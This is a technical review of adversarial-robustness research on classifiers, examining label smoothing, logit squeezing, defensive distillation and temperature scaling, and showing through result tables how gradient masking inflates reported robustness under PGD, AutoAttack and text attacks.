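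That proof does not apply to Shafahi and colleagues' networks, which classify each image once, without a vote. Even with a vote, the guarantee would be small. At σ = 20/255 and p = 0.99, it would cover perturbations up to a Euclidean length of about 47/255, whereas changing every value by 8/255 produces a perturbation of length 443/255.

The linear estimate is also unreliable for choosing the best noise level. Shafahi and colleagues report that weaker noise gave larger values of ε_L and higher accuracy under FGSM, but stronger noise gave higher accuracy under iterative attacks. A network with a larger ε_L could therefore be easier to fool with PGD.

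### The CIFAR results

For CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues trained a large standard network, WideResNet-28-10, and attacked it with perturbations of up to 8/255. The table compares four networks trained for 160,000 iterations with Mądry and colleagues' network. Noise levels are in units of 1/255. The transferred examples came from a public adversarially trained model.

| Training | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps, cross-entropy | PGD, 20 steps, margin loss | Transferred PGD, 7 steps |
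|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezing of 10, noise 20 | 92.68% | 76.37% | 52.55% | 48.78% | 70.75% |
| Squeezing of 10, noise 30 | 90.49% | 72.08% | 52.30% | 49.73% | 67.05% |
| Smoothing of 0.95, noise 20 | 92.88% | 75.25% | 43.00% | 41.29% | 71.58% |
| Smoothing of 0.95, noise 30 | 90.70% | 64.77% | 53.93% | 40.68% | 68.33% |
| Adversarial training | 87.25% | 56.22% | 45.84% | 46.90% | 63.39% |

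Under a PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss, the first squeezed network is 6.7 points more accurate than the adversarially trained network, and it is also more accurate on clean images. Training also took less computation. Shafahi and colleagues count 80,000 iterations of seven-step adversarial training as 640,000 ordinary iterations, four times as many as these networks needed.

Changing the attack's loss reduces the lead over adversarial training. Using the lower PGD accuracy for each network, the first squeezed network has 48.78% and the adversarially trained one 45.84%. The highest accuracy under cross-entropy, 53.93% for the smoothed network with noise of 30, drops to 40.68% under the margin loss, below adversarial training. Another smoothed network, with noise of 40 and twice as many iterations, fell from 46.82% to 19.27%. Both tests used the same images and perturbation limit, so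 at least 27 points of the higher figure came from the cross-entropy attack failing to find adversarial examples that existed.

Going from one attack step (FGSM) to twenty lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy by about ten points and the squeezed networks' accuracy by 20 to 24, which suggests that the gradient at the starting point is less useful for attacking the squeezed networks. Another label-smoothed network, with a factor of 0.9 and half as many iterations, had 2.04% accuracy under FGSM but 33.89% under 20-step PGD on the same loss. A one-step attack should not be that much stronger than a twenty-step attack within the same limit, so either the network severely masks its gradients or the table contains an error.

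Under the transfer attack, the networks trained with the penalties scored 67% to 72%, against 63.39% for the adversarially trained network. Much of that advantage came from higher clean accuracy, since the attack took 21.9 points off the first squeezed network and 23.9 off the adversarially trained one. The choice of source model may also have favoured the penalties, because examples made on an adversarially trained model probably transfer best to a model trained the same way.

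Still, these networks passed a test that Fu and colleagues' smoothed network failed, because every network in the table has higher accuracy under transferred PGD than under white-box PGD. Passing this test doesn't rule out masking, though, since the result depends on how good the transferred examples are.

On CIFAR-100, a network trained with logit squeezing of 5 and Gaussian noise of 20 kept 30.91% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and 26.00% under 200. The adversarially trained comparison network kept 17.08% and 16.50%, but it was trained on only two-step PGD examples, a weak form of adversarial training. Summers and Dinneen's adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network, a smaller design, kept 23.6% under 20 steps at a slightly lower perturbation limit. Shafahi and colleagues report only cross-entropy attacks on this dataset. Training with squeezing and noise was modestly faster, taking 28.8 hours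 compared with 34.3 for adversarial training.

### How much the checks can show

Shafahi and colleagues knew that a distorted loss surface could produce such figures, and they ran several checks. They ran all of them on the CIFAR-10 network with squeezing of 10 and noise of 30, which is a different network from the one that produced the 52.55% figure.

They first tried restarting 20-step PGD on the cross-entropy loss. Accuracy fell from 52.3% with one start to 49.86% with eight, and a ninth did not lower it further. Unlucky starting points are therefore unlikely to explain most of the network's measured accuracy. There could still be images on which very few starts succeed, because at a success rate of 1% per start, all nine fail 91% of the time. The restarts also used the less effective loss. A single run on the margin loss had already lowered accuracy to 49.73%, slightly below the result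 of all nine starts.

Adding steps to the margin-loss attack did more damage:

| PGD steps | 20 | 40 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.73% | 45.33% | 42.36% | 41.58% | 40.94% |

The 8.8-point drop is larger than the squeezed network's lead over adversarial training, although Shafahi and colleagues describe the effect of extra steps as insubstantial. They concede that, under such attacks, the squeezed network is less robust than the adversarially trained model. Summers and Dinneen's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, by contrast, lost 0.1 points between 20 and 1,000 steps. The squeezed network's curve flattens towards the end, which suggests that this attack had nearly converged. A different loss, step size or starting point could still lower the network's accuracy, and the 1,000-step attack was not combined with restarts.

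The third check removed the perturbation limit, as Athalye and colleagues had recommended. An attacker who can change each pixel by any amount can replace the image with a picture of something else, so a working attack must reduce accuracy to zero. Accuracy did fall to zero after 200 steps. With a limit of 50/255, about six times the usual 8/255, accuracy was still 14.48% after 30 steps. The check shows that the gradients carry some information, but it cannot show that PGD finds the nearest adversarial examples, which are the ones that matter at 8/255.

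Finally, they plotted the cross-entropy loss around eight test images, up to 10/255 along two random directions, and saw none of the convoluted shapes associated with masking. In a second set of plots, the loss changed a lot along the sign of the gradient and little along a random direction. This is evidence against small peaks like those Mosbach and colleagues saw around some images for their squeezed CIFAR-10 network. But such plots sample very few directions, and a gradient can raise the loss nearby without leading to an adversarial example, as in Ma and colleagues' one-dimensional case.

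The checks at 8/255 varied the number of steps, the number of restarts and the loss (one of two), mostly one at a time. They did not include the larger steps and distant starting points that Fu and colleagues used to break a smoothed network, or the targeted attack that reduced the accuracy of Kanai and colleagues' networks to zero.

### Evidence from other researchers

The 2018 re-test by Mosbach and colleagues is close to conclusive evidence that moderate squeezing fails on MNIST. Their squeezed network used a penalty weight of 0.5 and noise of 0.5, nominally the same as one of Shafahi and colleagues' networks, and the two had similar accuracy under 40-step PGD (70.6% and 72.44%, respectively). Under Mosbach and colleagues' strongest attack, their network's accuracy was only 5.0%. The penalty formulas differ somewhat, so the networks are not exact copies, but nothing in the published figures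 suggests that Shafahi and colleagues' network would have done much better.

The re-test does not settle the CIFAR-10 case, because its settings differed from those of Shafahi and colleagues. Mosbach and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.25, noise of about 15/255 and a smaller network, and allowed attacks of up to 16/255. Shafahi and colleagues used a weight of 10 and noise of 20/255 or 30/255, and allowed attacks of up to 8/255. Their network also lost far less accuracy under its strongest test than Mosbach and colleagues' network did, though that test was weaker.

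Two other sources are sceptical but add little detail. Lee and colleagues' negative verdict on label smoothing with Gaussian noise rests on their own curvature measure. Li (2020) reports in the reading notes *Adversarial Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* that the paper was a withdrawn conference submission and that its reviewers had offered evidence of possible gradient masking.

No independent AutoAttack test of these networks appears to have been published. AutoAttack would be the obvious next test because it includes both a targeted loss and a gradient-free search. For now, 40.94% is only an upper bound on the robust accuracy of the squeezed CIFAR-10 network that Shafahi and colleagues tested most thoroughly. The algebra of noise suggests that the true figure could be above zero, but no lower bound confirms this.

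## Confidence alone: defensive distillation and temperature scaling

Label smoothing and logit squeezing lower a network's confidence, but they also change its weights, so either change could raise accuracy under attack. Temperature offers a way to study confidence on its own. It divides every logit by a positive number T before softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Dividing a trained network's logits by a temperature T makes the network more confident if T is below 1 and less confident if T is above 1. This never changes the predicted class, so exactly the same perturbations fool the network. If changing T after training raises accuracy under attack, the entire gain comes from the attack failing to find perturbations that still exist.

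### Defensive distillation

The best-known defence of this kind is older than logit pairing. Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. It has four steps:

1. Train a "teacher" network at a high softmax temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the teacher's probabilities for every training image at that temperature.
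3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities instead of the original labels, again at that temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

The attack made large changes to a small share of the pixels, at most 112 of the 784 in an MNIST image, to make the network predict a chosen wrong class. Distillation at temperature T = 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

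Papernot and colleagues attributed this to smoothness. For fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the probabilities change more slowly with the input, and they expected the weights to preserve this property once T returned to 1. Their gradient measurements seemed to support this. At T = 100, the average gradient was below 10^−40 for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. But they used 32-bit arithmetic, whose smallest positive full-precision number is about 1.2 × 10^−38. Averages below that level are a sign of numbers rounding to zero, and are little evidence of how smooth the network is.

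In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) pointed out that a network trained at temperature T learns to make its logits about T times larger, which cancels the softmax's division by T. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with distillation at T = 100. When the temperature returns to 1, the larger logits are no longer divided by T, so the network becomes extremely confident, almost exactly as in the earlier example of multiplying the logits 5, 3 and 0 by 100.

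Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence also withstood FGSM. This adds little evidence of robustness, because FGSM also fails when the gradient rounds to zero.

To break the defence, Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T before computing the gradient and made two small changes to how the attack chose pixels. Against a distilled MNIST network with T = 100, the attack produced the chosen class 96.4% of the time and changed about 36 pixels on average. The same attack, which they had tuned for distilled networks, succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network and changed about 45 pixels.

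In their longer paper, Carlini and Wagner showed that an older optimisation attack also worked again if it either divided the logits by T or used a loss based on the logits. Their own logit-based attacks always succeeded, with or without distillation. But a version of the few-pixel attack that used the gradients of the logits still failed, because it gave every change in a logit equal weight. Raising a wrong logit from −100 to −90 barely changes the probabilities, while lowering the leading logit from 10 to 0 can change them greatly. Distillation made this flaw worse by enlarging the logits.

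*Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attackers can evade the original method, connects the failure to gradient masking and proposes a variant. Like the original, the variant needs no adversarial examples during training.

### How temperature changes the attack's gradient

Temperature adds a factor of 1/T to the cross-entropy gradient given earlier. The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to 1 − p_y, the weight on the correct logit, so the gradient can be rewritten as

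∇_x L = (1/T) Σ_{i≠y} p_i (∇_x z_i − ∇_x z_y)

Each difference in brackets is the direction that most quickly raises one wrong logit relative to the correct one. The attack follows a sum of these directions, weighted by the probabilities of the wrong classes. Dividing the weights by their total, 1 − p_y, separates the size of the gradient from its direction:

∇_x L = ((1 − p_y)/T) · Σ_{i≠y} w_i (∇_x z_i − ∇_x z_y), where w_i = p_i / (1 − p_y)

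For the logits 5, 3 and 0, with the first class correct, the values are:

| Temperature | 1 − p_y | Weight of the second class | Weight of the third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 10^−87 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.12 | 95% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.66 | 51% | 49% |

At T = 0.01, all the weight is on the nearest competitor, so in exact arithmetic the attack would move in the same direction as with the margin loss. But 32-bit arithmetic rounds 10^−87 to zero, so the attack loses that direction.

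At T = 100 the gradient is easy to store, but the attack pushes almost equally towards both wrong classes, even though one is much closer. With ten classes, each wrong class would get about a ninth of the weight. With only two classes, the single wrong class always has a weight of 1, so temperature affects only the gradient's size.

### Rounding errors in undefended networks

Extreme confidence can also arise without any defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect whether a voter had marked a bubble on a ballot. The task is easy and has two classes, and several networks gave one class a probability of almost 1. For a ResNet-20 trained only on clearly blank or filled bubbles, PGD's first gradient was exactly zero on all 1,000 bubbles tested.

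They traced the cause by comparing two similar images. One had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, so its second probability rounded to zero. The predicted probabilities then matched the label exactly, which left no gradient. The other had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, and its second probability, about 1.3 × 10^−16, was still large enough to give a gradient.

An attack can lose part of its gradient well before the whole gradient disappears. In 32-bit arithmetic, p_y rounds to 1 once the correct logit exceeds the others by about 17. A program that computes 1 − p_y by subtraction then gets zero, so the attack stops pushing the correct logit down. It can still push the wrong logits up until their probabilities underflow, which begins at a gap of about 87.

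Mahmood and colleagues compared two losses in APGD, the version of PGD used in AutoAttack. They attacked a ResNet-20 trained on a harder dataset that included ambiguous marks. With the cross-entropy loss, accuracy under attack rose from 16.8% at a perturbation limit of 4/255 to 64.7% at 16/255, although true robustness cannot rise with the limit. Accuracy was still 64.4% when the attack could change every pixel by any amount. With a loss based on the logits, accuracy was 0% at every limit.

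However, a network with zero gradients is not always fragile to small perturbations. The ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles kept 100% accuracy under both the cross-entropy and logit-based attacks at a perturbation limit of 8/255. With no limit, it still scored 100% under the cross-entropy attack but 0% under the logit-based one.

### Losses that do not depend on scale

The logit-based loss came from Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR):

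DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. Rescaling the logits or adding a constant to them does not change DLR. DLR also contains no exponentials, so confident predictions do not make it underflow. The ballot task has no third logit, so Mahmood and colleagues kept only the numerator, which turns DLR into the margin loss.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, criticise the margin and DLR losses for leaving out some of the logits, which may weaken the attack. They prefer to keep the cross-entropy and rescale its inputs. If Δ is the gap between the two largest logits, their loss is

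L = CE(t · z/Δ, y)

The attack treats Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient. An earlier version, MIFPE, set t to 1, so the largest logit was always 1 above the second largest. Logits of 5, 3 and 0 and logits of 500, 300 and 0 both become 2.5, 1.5 and 0. In both cases, the second class gets 82% of the weight and the third gets 18%.

Yu and colleagues looked for the t that minimises the worst possible rounding error relative to the size of the gradient term that lowers the margin. While the network still classifies the image correctly, that term is proportional to t(1 − p_y), with p_y computed after rescaling. For two classes this is t/(1 + e^t). It is small when t is near zero or large, and peaks at about t = 1.28, where the correct class has a probability of about 78%. Rounding therefore affects an attack least when the network is moderately confident. In their experiments on MNIST,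 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the loss with the optimised t produced stronger attacks than cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR or MIFPE.

### Changing a text classifier's temperature

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, tested the effect of confidence alone. They trained DeBERTa, a language model, to classify Rotten Tomatoes film reviews as positive or negative, then changed only the temperature used at test time. They altered the reviews with four standard attacks: TextFooler, PWWS and BAE, which replace words, and DeepWordBug, which changes characters.

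An attacker can try to undo the change with another temperature. In simple recalibration, the attacker chooses the temperature that best fits the model's probabilities to a labelled validation set. Raina and colleagues also searched for the temperature that gives the lowest validation accuracy under DeepWordBug. In both cases, the attacker finds adversarial examples on the rescaled model and submits them to the original. The examples still work because the two models predict the same class for every input.

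The table gives accuracy under attack. Clean accuracy was 88.96% in every row.

| Model and attacker | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.82% | 20.42% | 20.11% | 31.39% |
| Overconfident | 54.35% | 59.29% | 65.60% | 37.71% |
| Overconfident, simple recalibration | 17.82% | 20.45% | 21.64% | 31.39% |
| Underconfident | 20.98% | 25.17% | 32.18% | 31.21% |
| Underconfident, simple recalibration | 21.89% | 27.58% | 31.52% | 31.52% |
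| Underconfident, temperature search | 17.82% | 20.86% | 21.98% | 31.44% |

Making the model overconfident tripled its accuracy under TextFooler, and simple recalibration removed the whole gain. Recalibration did not work on the underconfident model because the fitting procedure failed, leaving average confidence almost unchanged (50.00007% before and 50.00004% after). The temperature search brought accuracy back to within two points of the ordinary model's under every attack.

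These attacks change text without following a gradient, but they still rely on small changes in probability. TextFooler and PWWS rank words by their influence on the model's output. Raina and colleagues compared the rankings for the ordinary and overconfident models and found average correlations of only 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS. With two classes and exact arithmetic, ranking words by their effect on the probability should give the same order at any temperature, because a larger logit gap always means a higher probability. The weak correlation for TextFooler therefore points to rounding, which makes a word appear to have no influence if the probability is rounded to 1 both with and without it.

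Rounding could also explain the small effect of underconfidence. Just above 0.5, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 6 × 10^−8 apart, so only about a dozen steps separate 50% from the model's average confidence. This gives the attack a coarse but usable signal.

### Overconfidence from the training procedure

A training method can cause the same problem by accident. Raina and colleagues noticed it in a form of adversarial training called Danskin's descent direction, which combines several adversarial examples to choose each weight update. A model trained this way had 56.54% accuracy under the TextFooler attack, but only 18.36% after simple recalibration.

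They traced the overconfidence to gradient normalisation, which rescales the gradient to the same length at every weight update. Average confidence on clean reviews was 99.97% with normalisation, 97.16% when they shortened only unusually long gradients, and 96.98% when they did neither. A likely reason is that gradients normally shrink as the training loss approaches zero, but normalisation keeps the updates large, so training continues to push the logits apart.

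Other training methods behaved the same way. Under TextFooler, PGD adversarial training had 19.92% accuracy without normalisation and 58.02% with it, but recalibration reduced the higher figure to 17.73%. Even ordinary training reached 47.22% with normalisation, and recalibration reduced that to 18.79%.

A transfer attack would not have revealed most of this vulnerability. Raina and colleagues made TextFooler examples on the ordinary model and tested them on the Danskin model. Its accuracy on them was 52.47%, about 34 points higher than after recalibration.

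### Training at a high temperature

Raina and colleagues also argue that training at a high temperature can provide real robustness. They train the model on ordinary labels at a temperature such as 200 and test it at a temperature of 1, much like defensive distillation without the teacher. With simple recalibration, accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes rose from 18.79% to 26.83% under the TextFooler attack and from 21.11% to 35.18% under DeepWordBug, while clean accuracy fell by one point. Without recalibration, accuracy under TextFooler was 56.62%, so most of the apparent gain was spurious.

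The rest may be real, but the evidence is limited. The TextFooler result varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 4.57 points, and Raina and colleagues did not report the stronger temperature search for these models. They ran a transfer attack, which left 46.90% accuracy under TextFooler, but their Danskin result shows that surviving such an attack rules out little. Simple recalibration is the better check because it had worked well on other overconfident models.

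The benefit also varied with the data. On AGNews, a set of news articles on four topics, raising the training temperature from 1 to 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.46% to 23.50%. With only 10,000 training articles, the same change raised accuracy from 32.33% to 38.33%. Raina and colleagues could not explain the difference.

One proposed explanation is that high-temperature training helps by pushing the logits further apart, so that an attack must change them more. But scaling up the logits and their gradients together adds no robustness, so any real gain must come from some other change in the network.

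### Low confidence and label smoothing

If label smoothing misleads attacks only by lowering confidence, making an ordinary model underconfident should have a similar effect. On Rotten Tomatoes, doing so raised accuracy under TextFooler by only about three points. However, that test has two classes, so we can't infer from it what happens when an attack averages over many wrong classes.

Raina and colleagues repeated the experiment on tasks with more classes. On AGNews, underconfidence raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.63% to 59.17%, although the model's decisions had not changed. On a set of tweets labelled with six emotions, it raised accuracy only from 5.77% to 6.78%. Low confidence can therefore hide a great deal of vulnerability, but the number of classes does not predict how much.

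The margin loss is a more direct test for images. Its gradient, ∇_x z_max − ∇_x z_y, contains no probabilities, and temperature only divides it by T, a factor that PGD discards when it takes the sign. Apart from rounding, PGD with the margin loss therefore takes the same steps at every temperature, so it would defeat any protection that came from low confidence alone. Yet Fu and colleagues' label-smoothed network scored almost the same under the margin loss as under cross-entropy. Smoothing must have changed how that network's logits respond to the image, and changing the temperature cannot undo that.

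Low confidence may still contribute in other networks, such as those Shafahi and colleagues trained with smoothing and noise, where the margin loss was much more effective than cross-entropy.

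## Label smoothing and logit penalties within adversarial training

Adversarial training already searches for harmful perturbations, so a penalty added to it does not have to produce robustness by itself. The penalty also acts on perturbed images as well as clean ones. The expected gain is therefore smaller than the gains claimed for smoothing or squeezing alone, but it is more likely to be real.

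### The combined objective

Let δ* be the worst perturbation that the training attack finds for an image x of class y. Training with both regularisers then minimises

E_(x,y) [ CE(q, p(x + δ*)) + (λ/2) · ‖z(x + δ*)‖² ]

where CE is the cross-entropy, q is the smoothed target with smoothing factor a, and p and z are the network's probabilities and logits. Setting λ = 0 leaves only label smoothing, and setting a = 0 leaves only logit squeezing.

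The attack that finds δ* should still use the true label. The smoothed loss is lowest at the optimal margin, about 2.8 for ten classes at a = 0.4, and rises on either side. If an image's margin is above this value, an attack that maximizes the smoothed loss may increase it further, and the network then trains on a harmless perturbation.

### Moderate smoothing on CIFAR-10

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, tested label smoothing as one of many training settings that researchers often leave unexamined. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10 against PGD attacks that used the true labels and a perturbation limit of 8/255, and kept the version of each network with the highest accuracy under PGD. The table gives results under ten-step PGD with five restarts and under the full AutoAttack.

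| Smoothing | ResNet-18, PGD | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet-34-10, PGD | WideResNet-34-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.58% | 48.51% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| 0.1 | 54.04% | 48.76% | 56.88% | 52.74% |
| 0.2 | 54.22% | 49.20% | 57.31% | 53.00% |
| 0.3 | 54.34% | 49.24% | 57.55% | 52.70% |
| 0.4 | 54.13% | 48.83% | 57.63% | 52.71% |

The largest gains under AutoAttack are 0.73 points for ResNet-18, at a smoothing of 0.3, and 0.81 points for the WideResNet, at 0.2. Accuracy on clean images changes by no more than about 0.2 points. Smoothing beyond these values reduces the gain under AutoAttack, but not always under PGD. On the WideResNet, PGD accuracy is highest at 0.4, where AutoAttack accuracy is lower than at 0.2.

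A longer test on ResNet-18 used 1,000 PGD steps and ten restarts. When the attack used the cross-entropy loss, smoothing of 0.4 raised accuracy from 52.31% to 52.96%. When it used the margin loss, the network trained with smoothing of 0.4 scored 50.44%, compared with 50.55% for the network without smoothing. The apparent benefit of strong smoothing depends on the attack's loss, as it did without adversarial training, but here the effect differs between the two losses by less than one point. Smoothing of 0.2 improved accuracy under the margin loss by 0.35 points.

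These networks show little sign of gradient masking, unlike the smoothed network that Fu and colleagues trained on clean images. Increasing the restarts from one to ten lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points at every smoothing strength. The gradient-free attack SPSA was much weaker than the gradient attacks, leaving accuracy at about 62% after 10,000 iterations.

A gain of 0.8 points is small enough that it could be due to chance. Pang and colleagues give only one figure per smoothing strength. However, they ran a different adversarial training method five times, and its AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.24 points. If smoothed networks vary about as much, the best gains are probably real.

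Other settings matter far more than label smoothing. Raising weight decay, a standard penalty on the size of the weights, from 0.0001 to 0.0005 lifted the WideResNet's AutoAttack accuracy from 46.43% to 52.19%, a gain about seven times the best from label smoothing. Label smoothing added less when the network was already better. With a smooth activation function, label smoothing of 0.1 raised accuracy by 0.31 points on the WideResNet and by only 0.02 points on a version twice as wide.

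Pang and colleagues attribute the benefit to better-calibrated confidence. Training on one-hot labels pushes the network towards full confidence on perturbed images, yet adversarially trained networks classify only 80% to 85% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and about half of the attacked ones. A softer target is closer to what the network can achieve. They did not test this explanation separately, and they advise careful evaluation of any defence that uses smoothing, because smoothing can mask gradients.

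### Squeezing and bounded logits

Pang and colleagues did not test logit squeezing. Kanai and colleagues did, alongside smoothing and the bounded function they had designed to replace tanh. It turns each pre-logit u into the logit γg(u), where

g(u) = 2(uσ(u) + σ(u) − uσ(u)²) − 1

and σ is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The curve peaks at about 1.2 when u is about 2.4, then sinks towards 1. The training loss stays the same, which Kanai and colleagues thought would suit adversarial training better than an extra penalty.

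With adversarial training, the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were as follows. Both APGD attacks used five restarts.

| Network | Attack | Adversarial training alone | With squeezing | With smoothing | With bounded function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | SPSA | 56.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 58.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Square Attack | 54.5% | 55.4% | 55.6% | 53.8% |
| ResNet-18 | APGD, cross-entropy | 48.6% | 50.8% | 50.5% | 51.5% |
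| ResNet-18 | APGD, targeted | 46.1% | 47.4% | 47.6% | 46.2% |
| WideResNet | SPSA | 60.6% | 61.5% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| WideResNet | Square Attack | 59.7% | 59.7% | 60.0% | 60.9% |
| WideResNet | APGD, cross-entropy | 53.1% | 53.0% | 54.0% | 55.9% |
| WideResNet | APGD, targeted | 51.6% | 51.4% | 52.0% | 51.0% |

The bounded function has the largest gains under the cross-entropy attack, at 2.9 and 2.8 points, but under the targeted attack it gains only 0.1 on ResNet-18 and loses 0.6 on the WideResNet. Almost all of its advantage came from the weaker attack's failure to find adversarial examples. Smoothing does better under the targeted attack, where it still gains 1.5 points on ResNet-18 and 0.4 on the WideResNet. Squeezing still gains 1.3 points on ResNet-18 but nothing on the WideResNet.

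Kanai and colleagues had tested whether the bounded function gave attacks misleading gradients, since its slope reverses past its peak. They generated PGD examples on a copy of the network with tanh in place of the function, then tried them on the original. This did not produce a better attack on the adversarially trained network. The test rules out one cause of attack failure, but the targeted results show that there was another.

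They also measured how much the cross-entropy changed when they moved an image by up to 16/255 along two random directions. The average range was 0.269 for adversarial training alone and 0.0068 with the bounded function, about forty times smaller. The smaller range is weak evidence that few adversarial examples remain, because limiting the logits also limits how far the loss can move, whether or not the predicted class changes.

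Even the surviving gains may be overestimated. Kanai and colleagues chose the best of several penalty strengths separately for each attack, trained one network per setting, and used no separate validation images. Adversarial training alone had no penalty strength to tune. If five networks differ only by chance, the best of them beats a single one by a little over one standard deviation on average. The targeted attack is also only one part of AutoAttack, though a strong one.

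On MNIST, with a test limit of 0.15, the regularisers changed accuracy under the targeted attack by −1.2 to +0.5 points. The larger of the two MNIST networks already scored 98.1% without them, leaving almost no room for improvement.

### A smoothed network that only looks robust

The training attack in these experiments took several steps. *Guidance Through Surrogate* shows what can happen with one. Its authors built a procedure, Mask-AT, specifically to produce false robustness:

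1. Add uniform random noise to every pixel, up to η times the perturbation limit in either direction.
2. Take one FGSM step from there, then pull each pixel back to within the limit.
3. Update the weights on the result, using a strongly smoothed label.

They used η = 6, so with a limit of 8/255 the noise reaches 48/255. If the FGSM step is also 8/255, it has no effect on the two-thirds of pixels that the noise has moved by 16/255 or more, because clipping returns them to the same end of the allowed range with or without the step. The perturbation in the "adversarial" training image is then mostly random noise at the 8/255 limit.

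A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without label smoothing had 0% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. Raising the smoothing factor to 0.75, with no other changes, increased this accuracy to about 75%.

The paper then attacks WideResNets using a surrogate, a second network trained without masking. The attack maximises a loss with two parts. The first rewards perturbations that make the target's logits point in the same direction as the surrogate's and away from the target's own logits on the clean image. The second is a cross-entropy computed after dividing the target's logits by their length and multiplying them, class by class, by the surrogate's. The attack still uses the target's gradients, but the surrogate helps it escape local maxima. The table compares Mask-AT with multi-step adversarial training that also used strong smoothing (0.5). All attacks had a perturbation limit of 8/255.

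| Dataset | Training | Clean images | PGD, 100 steps | Margin loss, 100 steps | Guided attack, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Mask-AT | 93.4% | 72.9% | 64.6% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Multi-step | 86.2% | 46.8% | 45.8% | 44.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mask-AT | 74.2% | 39.5% | 25.2% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Multi-step | 60.2% | 25.6% | 23.6% | 23.4% |
| SVHN | Mask-AT | 96.5% | 52.6% | 46.6% | 34.4% |
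| SVHN | Multi-step | 96.1% | 51.3% | 47.0% | 46.3% |

Mask-AT is more accurate than multi-step training on clean images and beats it under PGD on all three datasets, but loses on all three under the guided attack. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 34.7% after 20 steps to 29.7% after 50, so even 29.7% is probably too high. None of these figures comes from AutoAttack.

Published defences have the same problem. Feature Scattering also uses a smoothing factor of 0.5, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 42.0% under 100-step PGD but 1.1% under the guided attack. Changing the loss would have been enough to expose this defence, since the paper reports 44.8% accuracy under the AutoAttack component that uses the cross-entropy and 3.0% under the one that uses the difference of logits ratio.

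The paper tries to derive the masking from the training gradient, which for each logit is the predicted probability minus the target. It argues that smoothing the target makes this gradient smaller, but the short proof does not hold in general. For the correct class, smoothing shrinks the gradient only while the predicted probability is below the midpoint between the smoothed target and 1. A smaller training gradient also doesn't by itself imply a flatter surface around the image, so the experiment is much stronger evidence than the proof.

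With ten attack steps during training instead of one, the masking largely disappeared and strong smoothing barely changed robustness. Under the guided attack, multi-step training scored 44.0% on CIFAR-10 without smoothing and 44.7% with it, and the differences on CIFAR-100 and SVHN were 0.4 and 0.3 points. The paper warns that strong smoothing can reduce robustness, but its evidence is one small drop, from 52.8% to 51.9% on CIFAR-10, for TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. TRADES scored slightly higher with smoothing on the other two datasets.

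Combining single-step training with label smoothing does not always mask gradients. Pang and colleagues added smoothing of 0.1 to FastAT, a single-step method, and its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44.06% to 44.50%. The gradient masking in Mask-AT seems to come from combining heavy smoothing with random starts so large that the training attack barely works.

### Soft labels and robust overfitting

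Uniform smoothing treats all wrong classes alike. A picture of a truck gets the same small probability for "frog" as for "automobile". A soft label can be more specific if it comes from a teacher network, as in defensive distillation:

q(x) = (1 − λ) · y + λ · p_teacher(x)

Here λ is the weight on the teacher, and y is the one-hot label. Training on this target at temperature 1 is equivalent to knowledge distillation, which adds a penalty for differing from the teacher's probabilities. Label smoothing is the special case of a teacher that always gives every class the same probability. The network can also act as its own teacher, by keeping a running average of its past predictions for each training image:

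q_new(x) = m · q_old(x) + (1 − m) · p(x)

where m, just below 1, sets how slowly the label changes. Either way, a clear image keeps a nearly one-hot label and an ambiguous one gets a softer label.

Researchers turned to soft labels mainly because of robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then falls during adversarial training, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. Its robust accuracy peaked at 47.8% at epoch 108 and fell to 42.5% by the end. They cite earlier work in which distillation raised robust accuracy on the same dataset from 41% to 48%. These figures are close to the final and peak accuracy of their own network, so distillation may mostly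 have prevented the late decline.

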